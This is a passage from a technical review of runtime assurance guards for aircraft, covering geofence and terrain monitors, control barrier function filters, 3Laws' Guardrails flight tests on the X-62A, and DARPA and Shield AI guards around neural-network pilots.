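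Like ICAROUS, the guard depends on the autopilot for every fallback. If the autopilot stops sending signals, the guard registers a failure and commands the same autopilot to land. Ancel and colleagues acknowledge that a full version would need an independent, highly assured controller. The team ended each test soon after the autopilot changed mode, so the flights showed that the guard could start a fallback but did not test whether the fallback would have left people safer.

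### Assurance efficacy

Neogi and colleagues proposed assurance efficacy as a way to judge how much a fallback contributes to safety. They define it as the reduction in risk from a hazard compared with the same system without the fallback. If R₀ is the risk without it and R₁ the risk with it, the efficacy is

R₀ − R₁

The value applies only to a particular hazard, fallback and guard design, since a late monitor can waste a good fallback.

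Neogi and colleagues caution against measuring a fallback's benefit by simply subtracting risk figures, because those figures are hard to validate for new kinds of aircraft. They prefer to rank fallbacks, though only some pairs can be compared. Suppose motor failure has a 0.001 chance per flight and would cause 0.4 casualties on average, a risk of 0.0004 expected casualties per flight. A parachute that halves the harm or a monitor that halves the chance of failure would each reduce the risk to 0.0002. Neogi and colleagues would call the two incomparable rather than equal, because one reduces severity and the other reduces likelihood.

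They also warn against adding up risk reductions across hazards. One fallback might reduce a fatal hazard to a serious one, while another achieves a larger total by reducing several lesser hazards. Choosing the fallback with the larger total could leave the fatal hazard in place.

The definition measures only the hazard that the fallback is meant to reduce, so a return flight could score well for reducing the risk from a lost radio link even if it endangered people along the way. The risk ratio that LeClair and colleagues use for ground collision avoidance is stricter because it also counts the collisions a guard causes.

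Neogi and colleagues suggest that one simple, independent fallback may work better than several that need complex logic to choose between them. This counts against Langley's own design. Safeguard's software met NASA's standard for safety-critical work, but the team developed the risk software and selector to a lower, non-safety-critical class. An engineer can check Safeguard's geometry, but checking the risk estimate also requires checking expert probabilities, a battery model, population data and a forecast of the aircraft's fall.

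The added complexity is worthwhile if the risk estimate acts early and a simple guard remains as a backup. Safeguard's urgent alert normally triggers its own power cutter to end the flight. In the tests, however, the alert went through the selector and commanded the autopilot to land. Leaving the cutter connected would keep the simpler protection available if the risk estimate or the autopilot fails.

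## Blending a pilot's commands with safe ones

The F-16's automatic pull-up, Safeguard and EVAA all switch fully to a fallback. Another type of guard leaves the pilot partly in control. When the pilot pulls too hard or flies too close to a geofence, the guard changes the command enough to keep the aircraft safe.

AFRL has studied such guards mostly in theory and in spacecraft simulations. Guardrails, the example that flew on a jet, came from the company 3Laws and three universities. The Air Force Test Pilot School supplied the aircraft.

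### How AFRL classifies guards

Kerianne Hobbs, who leads AFRL's safe autonomy research, said in an AFRL profile that most of her doctoral work was on switching, and that optimisation-based guards were starting to advance. In *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, Hobbs and Li (2023) call runtime assurance the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers until engineers can prove properties of neural networks directly.

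Hobbs and colleagues classify guards by several design choices, including these:

| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the safe set | Explicit: calculate its boundary before flight | Implicit: simulate the fallback during flight |
| Intervening | Switch to the fallback | Filter the command, changing it as little as safety requires |
| Returning control after a switch | Latched: wait for a separate release condition | Unlatched: return control once the trip condition clears |

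Auto GCAS is an implicit, latched, switching guard.

An unlatched switch can chatter near the boundary, which wears out actuators and gives passengers a rough ride. A filter avoids this because its corrections grow gradually, but it needs more mathematics and usually more computing power.

### The filter as an optimisation problem

Let x be the aircraft's state, such as its position and speed, and let h(x) be a function that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. The set is forward invariant if an aircraft that starts inside it always stays inside. To keep the aircraft inside, the guard must stop h from falling once it reaches zero.

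A filter that acted only at the boundary would be abrupt, so designers use a condition that applies everywhere in the set:

dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The condition lets h fall quickly far from the boundary, but the permitted rate shrinks as h does and reaches zero at the boundary. If the aircraft always has an available command that meets the condition, h is called a control barrier function.

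The filter then solves this problem many times a second, where u_des is the command the pilot or autopilot wants:

choose u to minimise |u − u_des|², subject to dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

The drone from the first section, which can brake at a = 5 metres per second squared, makes a one-dimensional example. It is d metres from a fence and approaching at speed v, and u is its acceleration towards the fence. A suitable barrier function is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop:

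h = d − v²/2a

Its rate of change is −v(1 + u/a). With α(h) = kh, the condition becomes

u ≤ a(kh/v − 1)

For a drone moving at 10 metres per second, with k = 0.5 per second, the limits are:

| Distance to the fence | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 40 m | 5 m/s² |
| 30 m | 20 m | 0 |
| 20 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0 | −5 m/s² |

At 20 metres, the filter turns a command to accelerate into gentle braking at 2.5, but leaves a command to brake at 3 unchanged. An ideal switching guard would do nothing until the drone was 10 metres away and then brake as hard as possible. A larger k makes the filter behave more like a switching guard. When Hobbs and colleagues simulated a similar vehicle, the filters were slightly more conservative than the switching guards because of α.

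Choosing h is the hard part. Plain distance to the fence would not work because its rate of change is −v, which the drone's acceleration does not affect at that instant, so the filter would have nothing to adjust. The function must also leave a workable command at every point in the safe set. The stopping distance ensures this for a drone on a line, but nobody can simply write down such a function for a jet that rolls, turns and climbs.

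### Several limits in one filter

A filter can enforce several limits at once by giving each its own condition. *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering* (McQuinn, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024), a study involving AFRL, simulated a small satellite turning and pointing. The filter had to keep the satellite pointed where it could communicate and generate power, while avoiding forbidden directions, overheating and excessive rotation. The study was meant to prepare for satellites that inspect other spacecraft, but it did not simulate an inspection.

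EVAA gives control to one monitor at a time. A filter instead searches for a command that satisfies every limit, so it does not have to break one limit to meet another if such a command exists.

When no command satisfies every limit, the filter can relax the less important ones. Suppose one limit requires an acceleration of at least 2 and another allows at most 1. If the filter may relax only the second, it commands 2 and exceeds that limit by 1, the smallest possible violation. McQuinn and colleagues penalize each violation very heavily, with a weight such as 10¹², so that the filter relaxes a limit only when it has to. As in EVAA, someone must decide in advance which limits matter most.

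### How Guardrails finds a safe set

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that needs no explicit formula for the safe set. Like Auto GCAS, Guardrails simulates its fallback in flight. It uses the result to set how much of the pilot's command to pass on.

From the current state x, the computer predicts the state φ(t, x) that the aircraft would reach after flying the fallback for t seconds. The forecast covers a horizon of T seconds. Guardrails then calculates

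h_I(x) = min { h_b(φ(T, x)), min h(φ(t, x)) for t from 0 to T }

The function h is positive while the aircraft is within its limits, and h_b is positive once the aircraft has reached a condition that the fallback can maintain indefinitely, such as level flight away from a fence. The value of h_I is the smallest margin along the predicted path, so it is positive only if the whole path stays within the limits and ends in such a condition.

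The underlying theorem is that the set where h_I ≥ 0 is forward invariant under the fallback, meaning that an aircraft in the set stays there while it flies the fallback. After one second of the fallback, the rest of the predicted path is still within limits, and the extra second at the end lies in the region that the fallback never leaves, so the aircraft still has a complete safe path. The theorem assumes that such a final region exists and that the fallback's commands change without sudden jumps.

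Guardrails then mixes the two commands:

u = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback's command

λ = e^(−β × max(0, h_I))

λ is close to 0 far from any limit, where the pilot has nearly full control, and rises to 1 at the edge of the safe set, where the fallback has full control. The constant β sets how sharply control shifts between the pilot and the fallback.

Mixing two commands can be unsafe. If a pilot steers left around a tower and the fallback steers right, an equal mixture sends the aircraft straight at it. Guardrails avoids this, in theory, because the fallback's share reaches 100 percent at the boundary of the safe set, where the aircraft still has room to complete the fallback manoeuvre. A second theorem shows that the mixture keeps the aircraft in the set if the pilot's command also does not jump when the aircraft's state changes slightly.

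Hobbs and colleagues had listed interpolation between the pilot's command and the safe one as one of several rules of thumb for reducing chatter. Guardrails develops it into a method with a proof.

### An approach to an altitude floor

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A jet flies at 200 metres per second in a 10-degree dive, starting well above an altitude floor. The pilot leaves the stick still, which commands about 1 g and holds the dive angle. The fallback pulls 2 g until the jet is climbing gently, and the jet responds at once.

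A 2 g pull-up has a radius of V²/g, about 4,077 metres, so recovering from the 10-degree dive costs about 62 metres of height. At 400 metres above the floor, h_I is therefore about 338 metres. With β = 0.01 per metre, the descent goes as follows:

| Height above the floor | Dive angle | h_I | λ | Load factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 356 m | 9.6° | 300 m | 0.05 | 1.04 g |
| 281 m | 9.1° | 230 m | 0.10 | 1.09 g |
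| 200 m | 8.0° | 161 m | 0.20 | 1.19 g |
| 146 m | 6.5° | 120 m | 0.30 | 1.30 g |
| 102 m | 4.1° | 92 m | 0.40 | 1.40 g |
| 78 m | 0° | 78 m | 0.46 | 1.46 g |

The jet levels out 78 metres above the floor, with the pilot still supplying more than half of the command. In this example, h_I falls at (1 − λ) times the rate of descent. As h_I approaches zero, λ approaches 1 and h_I stops falling, which illustrates the theorem.

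A switching guard would let the pilot dive to 62 metres and then pull the full 2 g, just touching the floor. Blending makes the recovery gentler but keeps the jet out of the lowest 78 metres of airspace. Raising β to 0.05 makes nearly all of that space usable again, because the jet then levels out about 1 metre above the floor at almost 2 g. But a half-second lag, which the model left out, would probably carry the jet through the floor.

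If the pilot keeps pushing the nose down and commands 0.5 g, the mixture supplies the 1 g needed for level flight when λ is one-third, which happens 110 metres above the floor. If the pilot pushes harder and commands 0 g, this balance point drops to 69 metres. The floor acts like a spring, and the jet tends to oscillate around the balance point because this simple version does little to damp the motion.

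### Why blending needs no gradients

The usual filter has to calculate how each possible command would change h. When h comes from a formula, as with the drone, this takes one line of algebra. When h comes from a simulated path, the computer has to calculate how a small change in any part of the aircraft's state would alter the whole path.

Singletary and colleagues model the jet with eight state variables: three angles, three position coordinates, roll rate and load factor. Tracking how each variable affects every other takes 64 equations beyond the original eight. Their earlier quadcopter model had 13 state variables and would need 169 extra equations. Blending needs only the value of h_I, so the computer simulates one path and skips both the extra equations and the optimisation.

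Unlike the ordinary filter, Guardrails also works when h is not smooth. When the aircraft must respect several limits, Guardrails sets h to the smallest of the individual margins. This function has a kink wherever one limit overtakes another as the closest, and its gradient is not well defined there.

The simpler calculation makes the guard alter some commands that are already safe, because λ depends on the aircraft's position and motion, not on the pilot's command. In the drone example, the filter left a safe command to brake at 3 unchanged, but a blended guard would mix in some harder braking. Singletary and colleagues wanted to restrict only motion towards a limit, and their guard came close to this, since λ dropped quickly once the pilot turned away.

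Blending is also hard to reconcile with the ASTM standard's rule that commands come from a single source, because a blended command has two. Hobbs and colleagues think the 2021 revision could allow filters, but a manufacturer would still have to persuade a regulator that a blend meets the rule's purpose.

### Who built it and who flew it

Andrew Singletary, the lead author, is co-founder and chief executive of 3Laws. His co-authors are Max Cohen of North Carolina State University, Tamas Molnar of Wichita State University and Aaron Ames of the California Institute of Technology. The Air Force Office of Scientific Research, AFRL's basic-research arm, funded the work. Molnar and Ames had also worked with Hobbs on an optimisation-based filter for collision avoidance and geofencing, but that work was done only in simulation.

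The aircraft was the X-62A VISTA (Variable In-flight Simulation Test Aircraft), an F-16 that Lockheed Martin modified to test new control software. The Test Pilot School's research division manages the X-62A program, according to the Air Force Test Center's *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*. A Lockheed Martin module passed the jet's state to Guardrails and converted the resulting commands into a form the flight controls could use. The pilot could take over from Guardrails and did so to end one run.

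Before the jet flights, the developers tried the method on quadcopters. The quadcopters' fallback was to stop, and one flying at more than 100 kilometres per hour stopped before reaching a vertical geofence.

### Fourteen attempts to break the limits

The team flew 14 test scenarios in five flights from Edwards Air Force Base in California between 9 and 20 September 2024. A human pilot flew the jet and tried to break the limits. For altitude and geofence limits, the fallback was a level 180-degree turn, left or right, whichever was shorter. Guardrails separately enforced load-factor limits by capping the command.

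| Limits | What the pilot did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 4 g | Pulled hard, commanding far more than 4 g | The command stayed within the limits, but the jet overshot them by fractions of a g |
| 18,700 to 22,700 ft | Pushed against the ceiling, then the floor | The jet stayed between them but bounced near the floor |
| Geofence | Flew straight at the fence, then tried to roll towards it for about 25 seconds | The jet turned parallel to the fence and stayed there |
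| Geofence and floor | Flew at the fence with the nose about 5 degrees down | The jet banked to about 60 degrees and pulled up |
| Geofence, floor and load factor | Attacked the limits repeatedly, in one run for 10 minutes | The jet respected the fence and floor, with slight overshoots in load factor |

Singletary and colleagues count all 14 scenarios as successes. This is fair for the fence and the altitude limits, which the jet never crossed. For load factor, it depends on accepting small violations. They plot the distances to the fence and the floor but do not state the closest approaches, so it is clearer that the jet stayed within these bounds than how much margin it had. Fourteen successes without a failure are also compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate of almost one in five.

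The flights' most distinctive result is that the jet could keep flying at a limit. In the geofence run, the jet flew along the fence while the pilot kept trying to roll into it, and Guardrails held λ close to 1. In the altitude run, λ stayed below 1, so the pilot kept some control even while pushing against the ceiling. A latched switching guard would have flown the jet away from the boundary each time.

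In one of the combined runs, the pilot turned away from the fence, got control back, and then banked 75 degrees to fly at it again while lowering the nose. Guardrails stopped the turn into the fence and let the pilot pull up from the floor, but limited the pull to 4 g.

The run also shows how the limits conflict. A level turn at 75 degrees of bank takes 1/cos 75°, or about 3.9 g. Under a 4 g limit, the aircraft has almost no extra lift available to stop a descent unless it first reduces its bank, which widens the turn.

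### Bouncing, early intervention and pilot authority

The bouncing near the floor came from rapid changes in λ as the pilot pushed down and the fallback pushed back. A more aggressive fallback, or a λ that rose faster, would have reduced it. The team made neither change because they wanted the pilot to keep adequate control near the boundary.

Guardrails also began to intervene relatively far from the floor. A sharper blending function would let the pilot get closer before feeling resistance, but the resistance would then be stiffer. The developers suggest improving the fallback as well, for example by making its bank angle depend on the distance to the fence so that the turn begins more gradually.

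The researchers adjusted the fallback partly in response to pilots' comments about how it felt, but the paper includes no pilot ratings or quotations. Its claim that the pilot would feel no abrupt changes rests on recorded commands and load factors, which cannot show whether a pilot near a limit understands how much control remains. Shared control could be more confusing than full handovers, which sometimes confused the team in Armstrong's early trial.

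### What the guarantee depends on

The theorems apply to a mathematical model of the jet, and Singletary and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on that model. The model treats the aircraft as a point that always moves exactly in the direction of its nose, leaves out wind, and represents the delays in roll and load factor with simple lags.

The load-factor overshoots came from this simplification. In the model, the load factor approaches the commanded value without passing it, so capping the command is enough, but the real jet went past the cap. Setting the cap slightly below the limit, or modelling the actuators more fully, would prevent the overshoots.

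Leaving out wind could matter more. At 200 metres per second and 60 degrees of bank, a 180-degree turn has a radius of about 2.4 kilometres and takes 37 seconds. A jet heading straight for a fence needs about 18 seconds to turn parallel to it. In that time, a wind of 25 metres per second towards the fence would carry the jet roughly 460 metres farther than the model predicts. Guardrails keeps updating its forecast from the jet's actual position, which corrects for past drift but not for future drift. To keep the guarantee in winds up to a known maximum, designers would have to add the resulting drift to the margin.

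The horizon T must be long enough for the simulated jet to finish the same turn. If the forecast ended after 20 seconds, the jet would still be turning, h_b would be negative, and Guardrails would take full control even when the fence was far away. A longer horizon avoids this, but Hobbs and colleagues point out that forecast errors can grow with the horizon.

The model also has no equation for changes in airspeed, yet the jet lost speed rapidly in some tests. A slower jet turns more tightly at the same bank angle, which helps near a fence, but its wings can produce less lift, so it may be unable to reach the load factor that the fallback requires. The developers propose adding limits on pitch angle and angle of attack.

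The fallback also has to leave the jet on a path that stays safe. In the tests, the fence was a single straight line, so flying directly away from it was safe indefinitely. Inside a closed region, a jet flying straight would eventually reach the opposite side. Hobbs and colleagues suggest ending such manoeuvres in a holding circle, which would need more room. Avoiding other aircraft would need a different fallback, since a level turn might put the jet in their path.

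The theorem's proof requires commands that do not jump. The fallback seems to break this requirement because it picks the shorter turn, so its command changes abruptly from left to right when the two turns are equally long. Singletary and colleagues do not give the exact implementation, which may avoid the problem, for example by fixing the direction once a turn begins. They also cite earlier results on why guarantees for simplified models can carry over to real machines, but they do not work out the margin that VISTA would need.

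### From a human pilot to an AI pilot

In July 2025, 3Laws and the Test Pilot School began extending Guardrails to AI pilots. Aerospace America reported that in the first phase, Guardrails was connected to an AI pilot in simulation and kept the aircraft safe even when the AI attempted unsafe manoeuvres. Singletary and Hobbs contributed to that report, so it is not an outside assessment, and it does not include the number of runs or violations.

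The mathematics applies to a neural network as well as a human pilot, as long as tiny changes in the aircraft's state do not make the network's commands jump. In practice the two may react differently. A human who feels the jet resisting can stop pushing, but if a network was trained without Guardrails, the jet would no longer respond as it had in training, and the network's corrections could set off oscillations like those between EVAA and the helicopters' automation. Training the network with Guardrails running might prevent this, though the network could then come to rely on Guardrails.

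The X-62A is a reasonable aircraft for testing this because its safety pilots can disconnect the AI independently (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*).

A flight test of this combination may already have happened. The Test Pilot School ran a program called HAVE HOLIDAYS on the X-62A in April 2026, but the Air Force did not make the program public until that August (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). The Air Force Test Center wrote that the program put another company's autonomous agent on the jet and tested "enhanced safety rules" to keep autonomous vehicles within limits set by the user. A photograph caption from Tinker Air Force Base (2026) dates one of the test missions to 29 April. The description could refer to Guardrails, but it doesn't mention Guardrails or 3Laws, and other software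 could enforce such rules. The published flight evidence for Guardrails therefore still comes from flights with human pilots.

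## Guards around neural networks in flight

The clearest public tests of a guard around a neural network come from DARPA's Assured Autonomy program. Collins Aerospace built the guards with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota, and Boeing supplied the networks and the aircraft. One network used a camera to steer an aircraft along a runway, and the other planned routes around traffic.

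AFRL mainly managed the contract for the program, which belonged to DARPA. AFCEA's *Air Force Research Laboratory Examining Autonomous Cyber Systems* lists AFRL's site in Rome, New York, as the contracting activity for a $7.8 million award to Rockwell Collins, now part of Collins Aerospace.

### Steering down a runway by camera

Boeing's taxiing network, TaxiNet, uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate cross-track error, which is the aircraft's distance to the left or right of the centreline, and heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the runway's. A conventional controller turns these estimates into steering commands. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, describe a network of about 100 layers with more than two million adjustable parameters.

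Boeing wanted the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes simulator tests in which the aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centreline. The aircraft had 10 seconds to get within 1.5 metres and had to stay there for the rest of the 30-second run.

Asaadi and colleagues had already found that the network was vulnerable to images unlike those in its training data. Such an image still produces two plausible numbers, so the controller cannot tell that anything is wrong. The guard that Cofer described therefore has three monitors that estimate cross-track error without the network:

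| Monitor | Method | When the guard uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up the measured velocity over time | By preference |
| Computer vision | Finds the centreline with conventional edge and pattern detection | When GPS is unavailable or less accurate |
| Inertial | Adds up the measured acceleration over time | When the other two are unavailable |

A selector continually picks the estimate with the highest confidence. A contingency manager predicts how far from the centreline the aircraft would be if it stopped, and commands NORMAL, SLOW or HALT, with braking as the fallback.

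SLOW exists because an aircraft stopped on a runway blocks other traffic. For illustration, suppose the aircraft must stay within 6 metres of the centreline, the monitor may be wrong by 1 metre, and the brakes can slow the aircraft by 2 metres per second squared. The network is steering 5 degrees off course at 10 metres per second. Stopping takes 25 metres, during which the aircraft drifts a further 2.2 metres sideways, so the guard must command HALT by the time the monitor reads 2.8 metres from the centreline.

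If the guard does nothing when the aircraft is 1 metre off, the network has about 2 seconds to correct the error before HALT. Slowing the aircraft to 5 metres per second allows HALT to be delayed until the aircraft is 4.5 metres off, which gives the network nearly 7 seconds. In that time, the images may improve or the monitor's estimate may become more certain.

### Networks trained at the wrong time of day

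The team deliberately trained networks badly to provoke failures. They trained one only on morning images and had it steer at 4 p.m., then trained another only on afternoon images and had it steer at noon. Both times, the guard intervened to keep the aircraft safe with SLOW and HALT commands based on the predicted cross-track error.

This was a sensible test because the defect was realistic and the monitors needed no prior information about it. But it is weak evidence of reliability, because Cofer showed individual runs without saying how many the team had made, how often the guard stopped the aircraft needlessly, or whether the runs took place in a simulator or on the aircraft. The program's page refers to a demonstration with a simulated defect, based on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform, but it gives no counts either.

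### Checking whether an image is familiar

The design also includes a confidence monitor, which checks whether the current image resembles the training data. It is used only to help decide when the network may resume after a SLOW or HALT.

Byun and Rayadurgam (2020), in *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance*, describe what is probably this monitor, since they worked under the same contract and tried it on a prototype taxiing system. They trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the image from them. Training pushes those numbers towards a standard bell curve centred on zero. If an image compresses to z₁, z₂ and so on up to z_κ, its confidence score is

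c = e^(−(z₁² + … + z_κ²)/2κ)

An image scores 1 if all its numbers are zero, 0.61 if all are one standard deviation from zero, and 0.14 if all are two standard deviations from zero. In the taxiing prototype, the score ran in real time and flagged skid marks and the end and edge of the runway, which were rarer in the training data.

The formula averages over all the numbers, so it can hide one extreme value among many ordinary ones. If all 32 numbers are at one standard deviation, the score is 0.61, and moving one of them to four lowers it only to 0.48. The autoencoder may also place an unfamiliar image near zero. Because the autoencoder is itself a neural network, using it as the only monitor would bring back the certification problem that the guard was meant to solve. Letting it help release the brakes is safer, because the three other monitors can apply them again.

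*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) tests a guard that brakes a taxiing aircraft to a stop when its camera images become too unfamiliar. In a flight simulator, a neural network estimated the aircraft's position from the images while the researchers added darkness, motion blur and other corruptions. More than 80 percent of the interrupted runs would otherwise have ended in failure, so fewer than a fifth of the interventions were unnecessary. That rate is tolerable for deliberately corrupted images, but it doesn't show how often the guard would stop an aircraft in ordinary conditions.

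### A second source for the same measurement

A geofence monitor can usually take the drone's position from its navigation system, regardless of how the autopilot chose its course. Monitoring the taxiing aircraft is harder because the network being checked is the one that estimates position. If the monitor used that estimate, it would miss the error when the network wrongly placed the aircraft on the centreline.

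Even if GPS or conventional vision can find the centreline, the aircraft still needs the network, because steering requires more precision than guarding. An estimate that may be wrong by a metre can keep an aircraft on the pavement, but is a poor basis for holding it within 1.5 metres of a line. The guard can also stop the aircraft when all its monitors become unreliable, whereas a steering system that did so would be of little use.

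The three sources are not fully independent. A steady velocity error of 0.05 metres per second puts the GPS estimate 3 metres out after a minute, so the vision monitor periodically resets it. The inertial monitor drifts faster, with an acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared producing a position error of 4.5 metres in 30 seconds, and it takes its starting point from one of the other two. If the vision monitor mistook the runway's edge line for its centreline, it could pass the error to both of the others, and all three would then give the same wrong position. Choosing the monitor with the highest confidence does not protect against one that reports high confidence in a wrong position.

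Taxiing is also unusually forgiving because the aircraft can brake. Once stopped, it stays on the runway even if its position is unknown, but an aircraft in the air has no equivalent way to stay safe.

### A network that plans a route around traffic

The collision avoidance network selects turns and speed changes based on the speeds and headings of its own aircraft and one intruder, and the distance and direction to the intruder and to the next safe point on the route. Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary trained it by trial and error over about a million encounters in a simple two-dimensional simulator, as described in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (2023).

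Connecting the network directly to the aircraft's controls caused oscillations. The software instead runs the network forward in the simple simulator and records the resulting path as 20 waypoints, 20 seconds apart. This takes less than 60 milliseconds. The aircraft's existing controller then flies the path. Training limited turns to 3 degrees per second, although the aircraft can turn at 5. At 60 metres per second, the tightest planned turn therefore has a radius of about 1,150 metres, compared with 690 metres at the aircraft's own limit.

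A complete path is much easier to guard than a stream of steering commands, because the guard can check it before the aircraft follows it. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, sets out the arrangement:

1. An alert from the detect-and-avoid system prompts both the network and a conventional backup planner to produce a plan.
2. The guard predicts the intruder's path and the aircraft's own path under each plan.
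3. It assesses whether each plan keeps the aircraft well clear.
4. A selector passes one of the two plans to the software that flies the aircraft.

The fallback is the backup planner's route. The monitor doesn't need a second source for the network's output, because the network chooses a route rather than measuring something. The monitor and both planners rely on the same position reports broadcast by the intruder, so a wrong report could cause errors in all three.

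### From simulation to two aircraft

In more than 10,000 random simulated encounters, the network avoided the intruder and returned to its route 98 percent of the time. Osipychev and colleagues concluded that it should not fly without a further safety layer. In most of the failures, however, the intruder started so close that a conflict was probably inevitable, and the backup planner would have failed too. An earlier alert would therefore help more than a better guard. The simulations also assumed that both aircraft's states were known perfectly and that the intruder never reacted.

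In 2021 the team demonstrated the network in a Cessna 208 Caravan, a single-engine turboprop, at Grant County International Airport in Washington state. Osipychev and colleagues left the flight data to a separate paper. Cofer shows a test aircraft and a second aircraft acting as the intruder, and lists four kinds of test:

- ordinary encounters from various directions
- a moving weather cell, which the aircraft also had to avoid
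- a deliberately defective network
- a new plan partway through, to extend the period that the guard had assessed

The defective network matters most because it gives the guard something to reject. Neither source reports the number of runs, how often the guard switched to the backup plan, or how closely the aircraft passed. The tests therefore show that engineers can build such a guard and fit it to a real aircraft, but not how dependable it is.

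Collins also examined one of Boeing's collision avoidance networks with Marabou, a tool that searches a whole range of inputs for violations of a rule. The network had flown in a controlled experiment with two light aircraft. It always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but not always from an oncoming one at the minimum permitted distance. In five of six typical encounters, the tool found outputs that differed from what the engineers expected, and in one case a tiny change in the input switched the command from a hard left turn to a right turn. Training had probably included too few close encounters of these kinds.

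The guard may not catch a controller that keeps alternating between a left-hand plan and a right-hand plan. Each plan could pass the safety check when it is proposed, but the switching would use up the distance the aircraft needs for either. Hobbs and colleagues caution that a guard does not replace confidence in the controller itself, and this fault is a good example of why.

Many aircraft don't broadcast their positions, and finding them with cameras would make the monitor's task even harder. Also working under Assured Autonomy, Muthali, Laine and Tomlin built a tracker that accounts for a vision network's uncertainty about unfamiliar objects (*Incorporating Data Uncertainty in Object Tracking Algorithms*, 2021). On a Boeing Cessna, it tracked an aircraft even though its training data contained no aircraft. On a road-traffic benchmark, it reduced false detections by about a fifth, but in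 scenes with unfamiliar objects it still missed 86 percent of all objects, so a monitor built on it would need another way to find traffic.

### Research at AFRL

Most of AFRL's own studies of guarded networks have not involved full-size aircraft. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022), Dunlap, Rowanhill and colleagues designed a guard for a neural network autopilot that flies in formation. The guard's limits cover collisions and a geofence, and come from a systematic study of how accidents could arise. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024), trained networks steered small drones, standing in for spacecraft, around an object to inspect it.

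Miller and colleagues used reinforcement learning in the guard itself, to find a switching rule that leaves the untrusted controller in charge as much as possible while keeping the system safe. They adjusted the rewards so that, in a deterministic model, an optimal rule with a total reward of zero or more is also safe. In most of their simulated scenarios, the untrusted controller stayed in control longer than it did under established methods. The safety result depends on the model and on finding that optimal rule, so an engineer would still have to verify the learned switch before using it on an aircraft.

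### AI pilots on the X-62A and XQ-67A

The Air Force's best-known AI flights are the mock dogfights of 2023, in which AI agents flew the X-62A against a crewed F-16. The protection Kohler documents is the jet's safety pilots, who served as both monitor and fallback and had to recognise danger in time. If two jets close at a combined 500 metres per second, they get 750 metres closer while a pilot takes 1.5 seconds to react.

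Someone has to act on a test rule, such as a minimum distance between the jets, so the rule is not an automatic guard. The X-62A may also have had automatic protection during the dogfights, but the presence of safety pilots is not evidence of it. The work on connecting Guardrails to an AI pilot, and the Air Force's later reference to "enhanced safety rules" on the same jet, come closer to describing an automatic guard.

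AFRL's XQ-67A, an uncrewed jet built by General Atomics, cannot carry a safety pilot. A person on the ground could intervene only through a radio link, which strengthens the case for an automatic guard. AviationPros' *XQ-67A Demonstrates Autonomy and Datalink Interoperability During High Desert Flight Test* (2025) reports a flight over the California desert with government-owned autonomy software, which exchanged data with crewed and uncrewed aircraft. The announcement covers mission computing, networking and power management. It mentions no monitor or fallback and does not specify whether the software included a neural network. The omission is weak evidence either way, because a manufacturer has little reason to describe safety software in a short announcement about data links.

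The same question arises for the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the uncrewed jets that the Air Force is developing to fly with its fighters. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* names Collins and Shield AI as suppliers of the mission software. The aircraft makers, Anduril and General Atomics, have to integrate it with the flight software. A guard would fit naturally between the mission software and the flight software. Collins and Shield AI have both worked on runtime guards, but that does not show that either has put one on these jets.

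### Shield AI's multi-monitor guard

Shield AI's project with Mark Skoog's company is the most direct route from EVAA to military autonomy software. By Logan's account, written for Shield AI, it began in autumn 2024. The guard sits between Hivemind, the company's mission software, and the flight controls. Logan describes three rounds of flights in 2025:

| Month | Aircraft | What the guard did |
|---|---|---|
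| June | Cessna 170 | Gave a "Pull Up" alert for simulated terrain |
| August | Believer, a radio-controlled aircraft | Intervened when Hivemind planned a route into simulated terrain |
| November | Bearhawk 5 | Kept clear of traffic in four types of encounter, then of traffic and terrain together |

The August flight is the most relevant because it is the only one in which Logan describes the guard overriding the company's AI software while the software was commanding the aircraft. It involved one hazard on a small model aircraft. Logan does not mention Hivemind in describing the two-monitor flights in November, so by this account the company had not yet shown several monitors restraining its AI at once.

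Shield AI planned to add avoidance of noncooperative aircraft, then integrate the guard with existing collision avoidance equipment. It also intended to offer the guard to customers by mid-2026 and described it as suitable for aircraft from small drones to Collaborative Combat Aircraft. Logan gives no failure counts or rates of needless intervention to support that claim of suitability.

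## What was verified and what had to be assumed

NASA Langley describes the cores of Safeguard and ICAROUS as formally verified, which means that someone has proved mathematically that a specification or program has a stated property. A guard has at least five layers that can fail, and a proof about one does not carry over to the rest:

- the algorithm, such as the test for whether a drone is inside its geofence
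- the code that carries out the algorithm
- the timing of the code and its integration with other software
- the input data, such as the drone's position and the fence's coordinates
- the physical effect of the fallback

### Theorems about traffic and fences

Langley's researchers used the Prototype Verification System (PVS), a proof assistant from the research institute SRI International. An engineer writes an algorithm and its required property in PVS's language, then builds a proof that PVS checks step by step. Each proof shows only that, if the inputs meet certain assumptions, the algorithm finishes and its output has the property.

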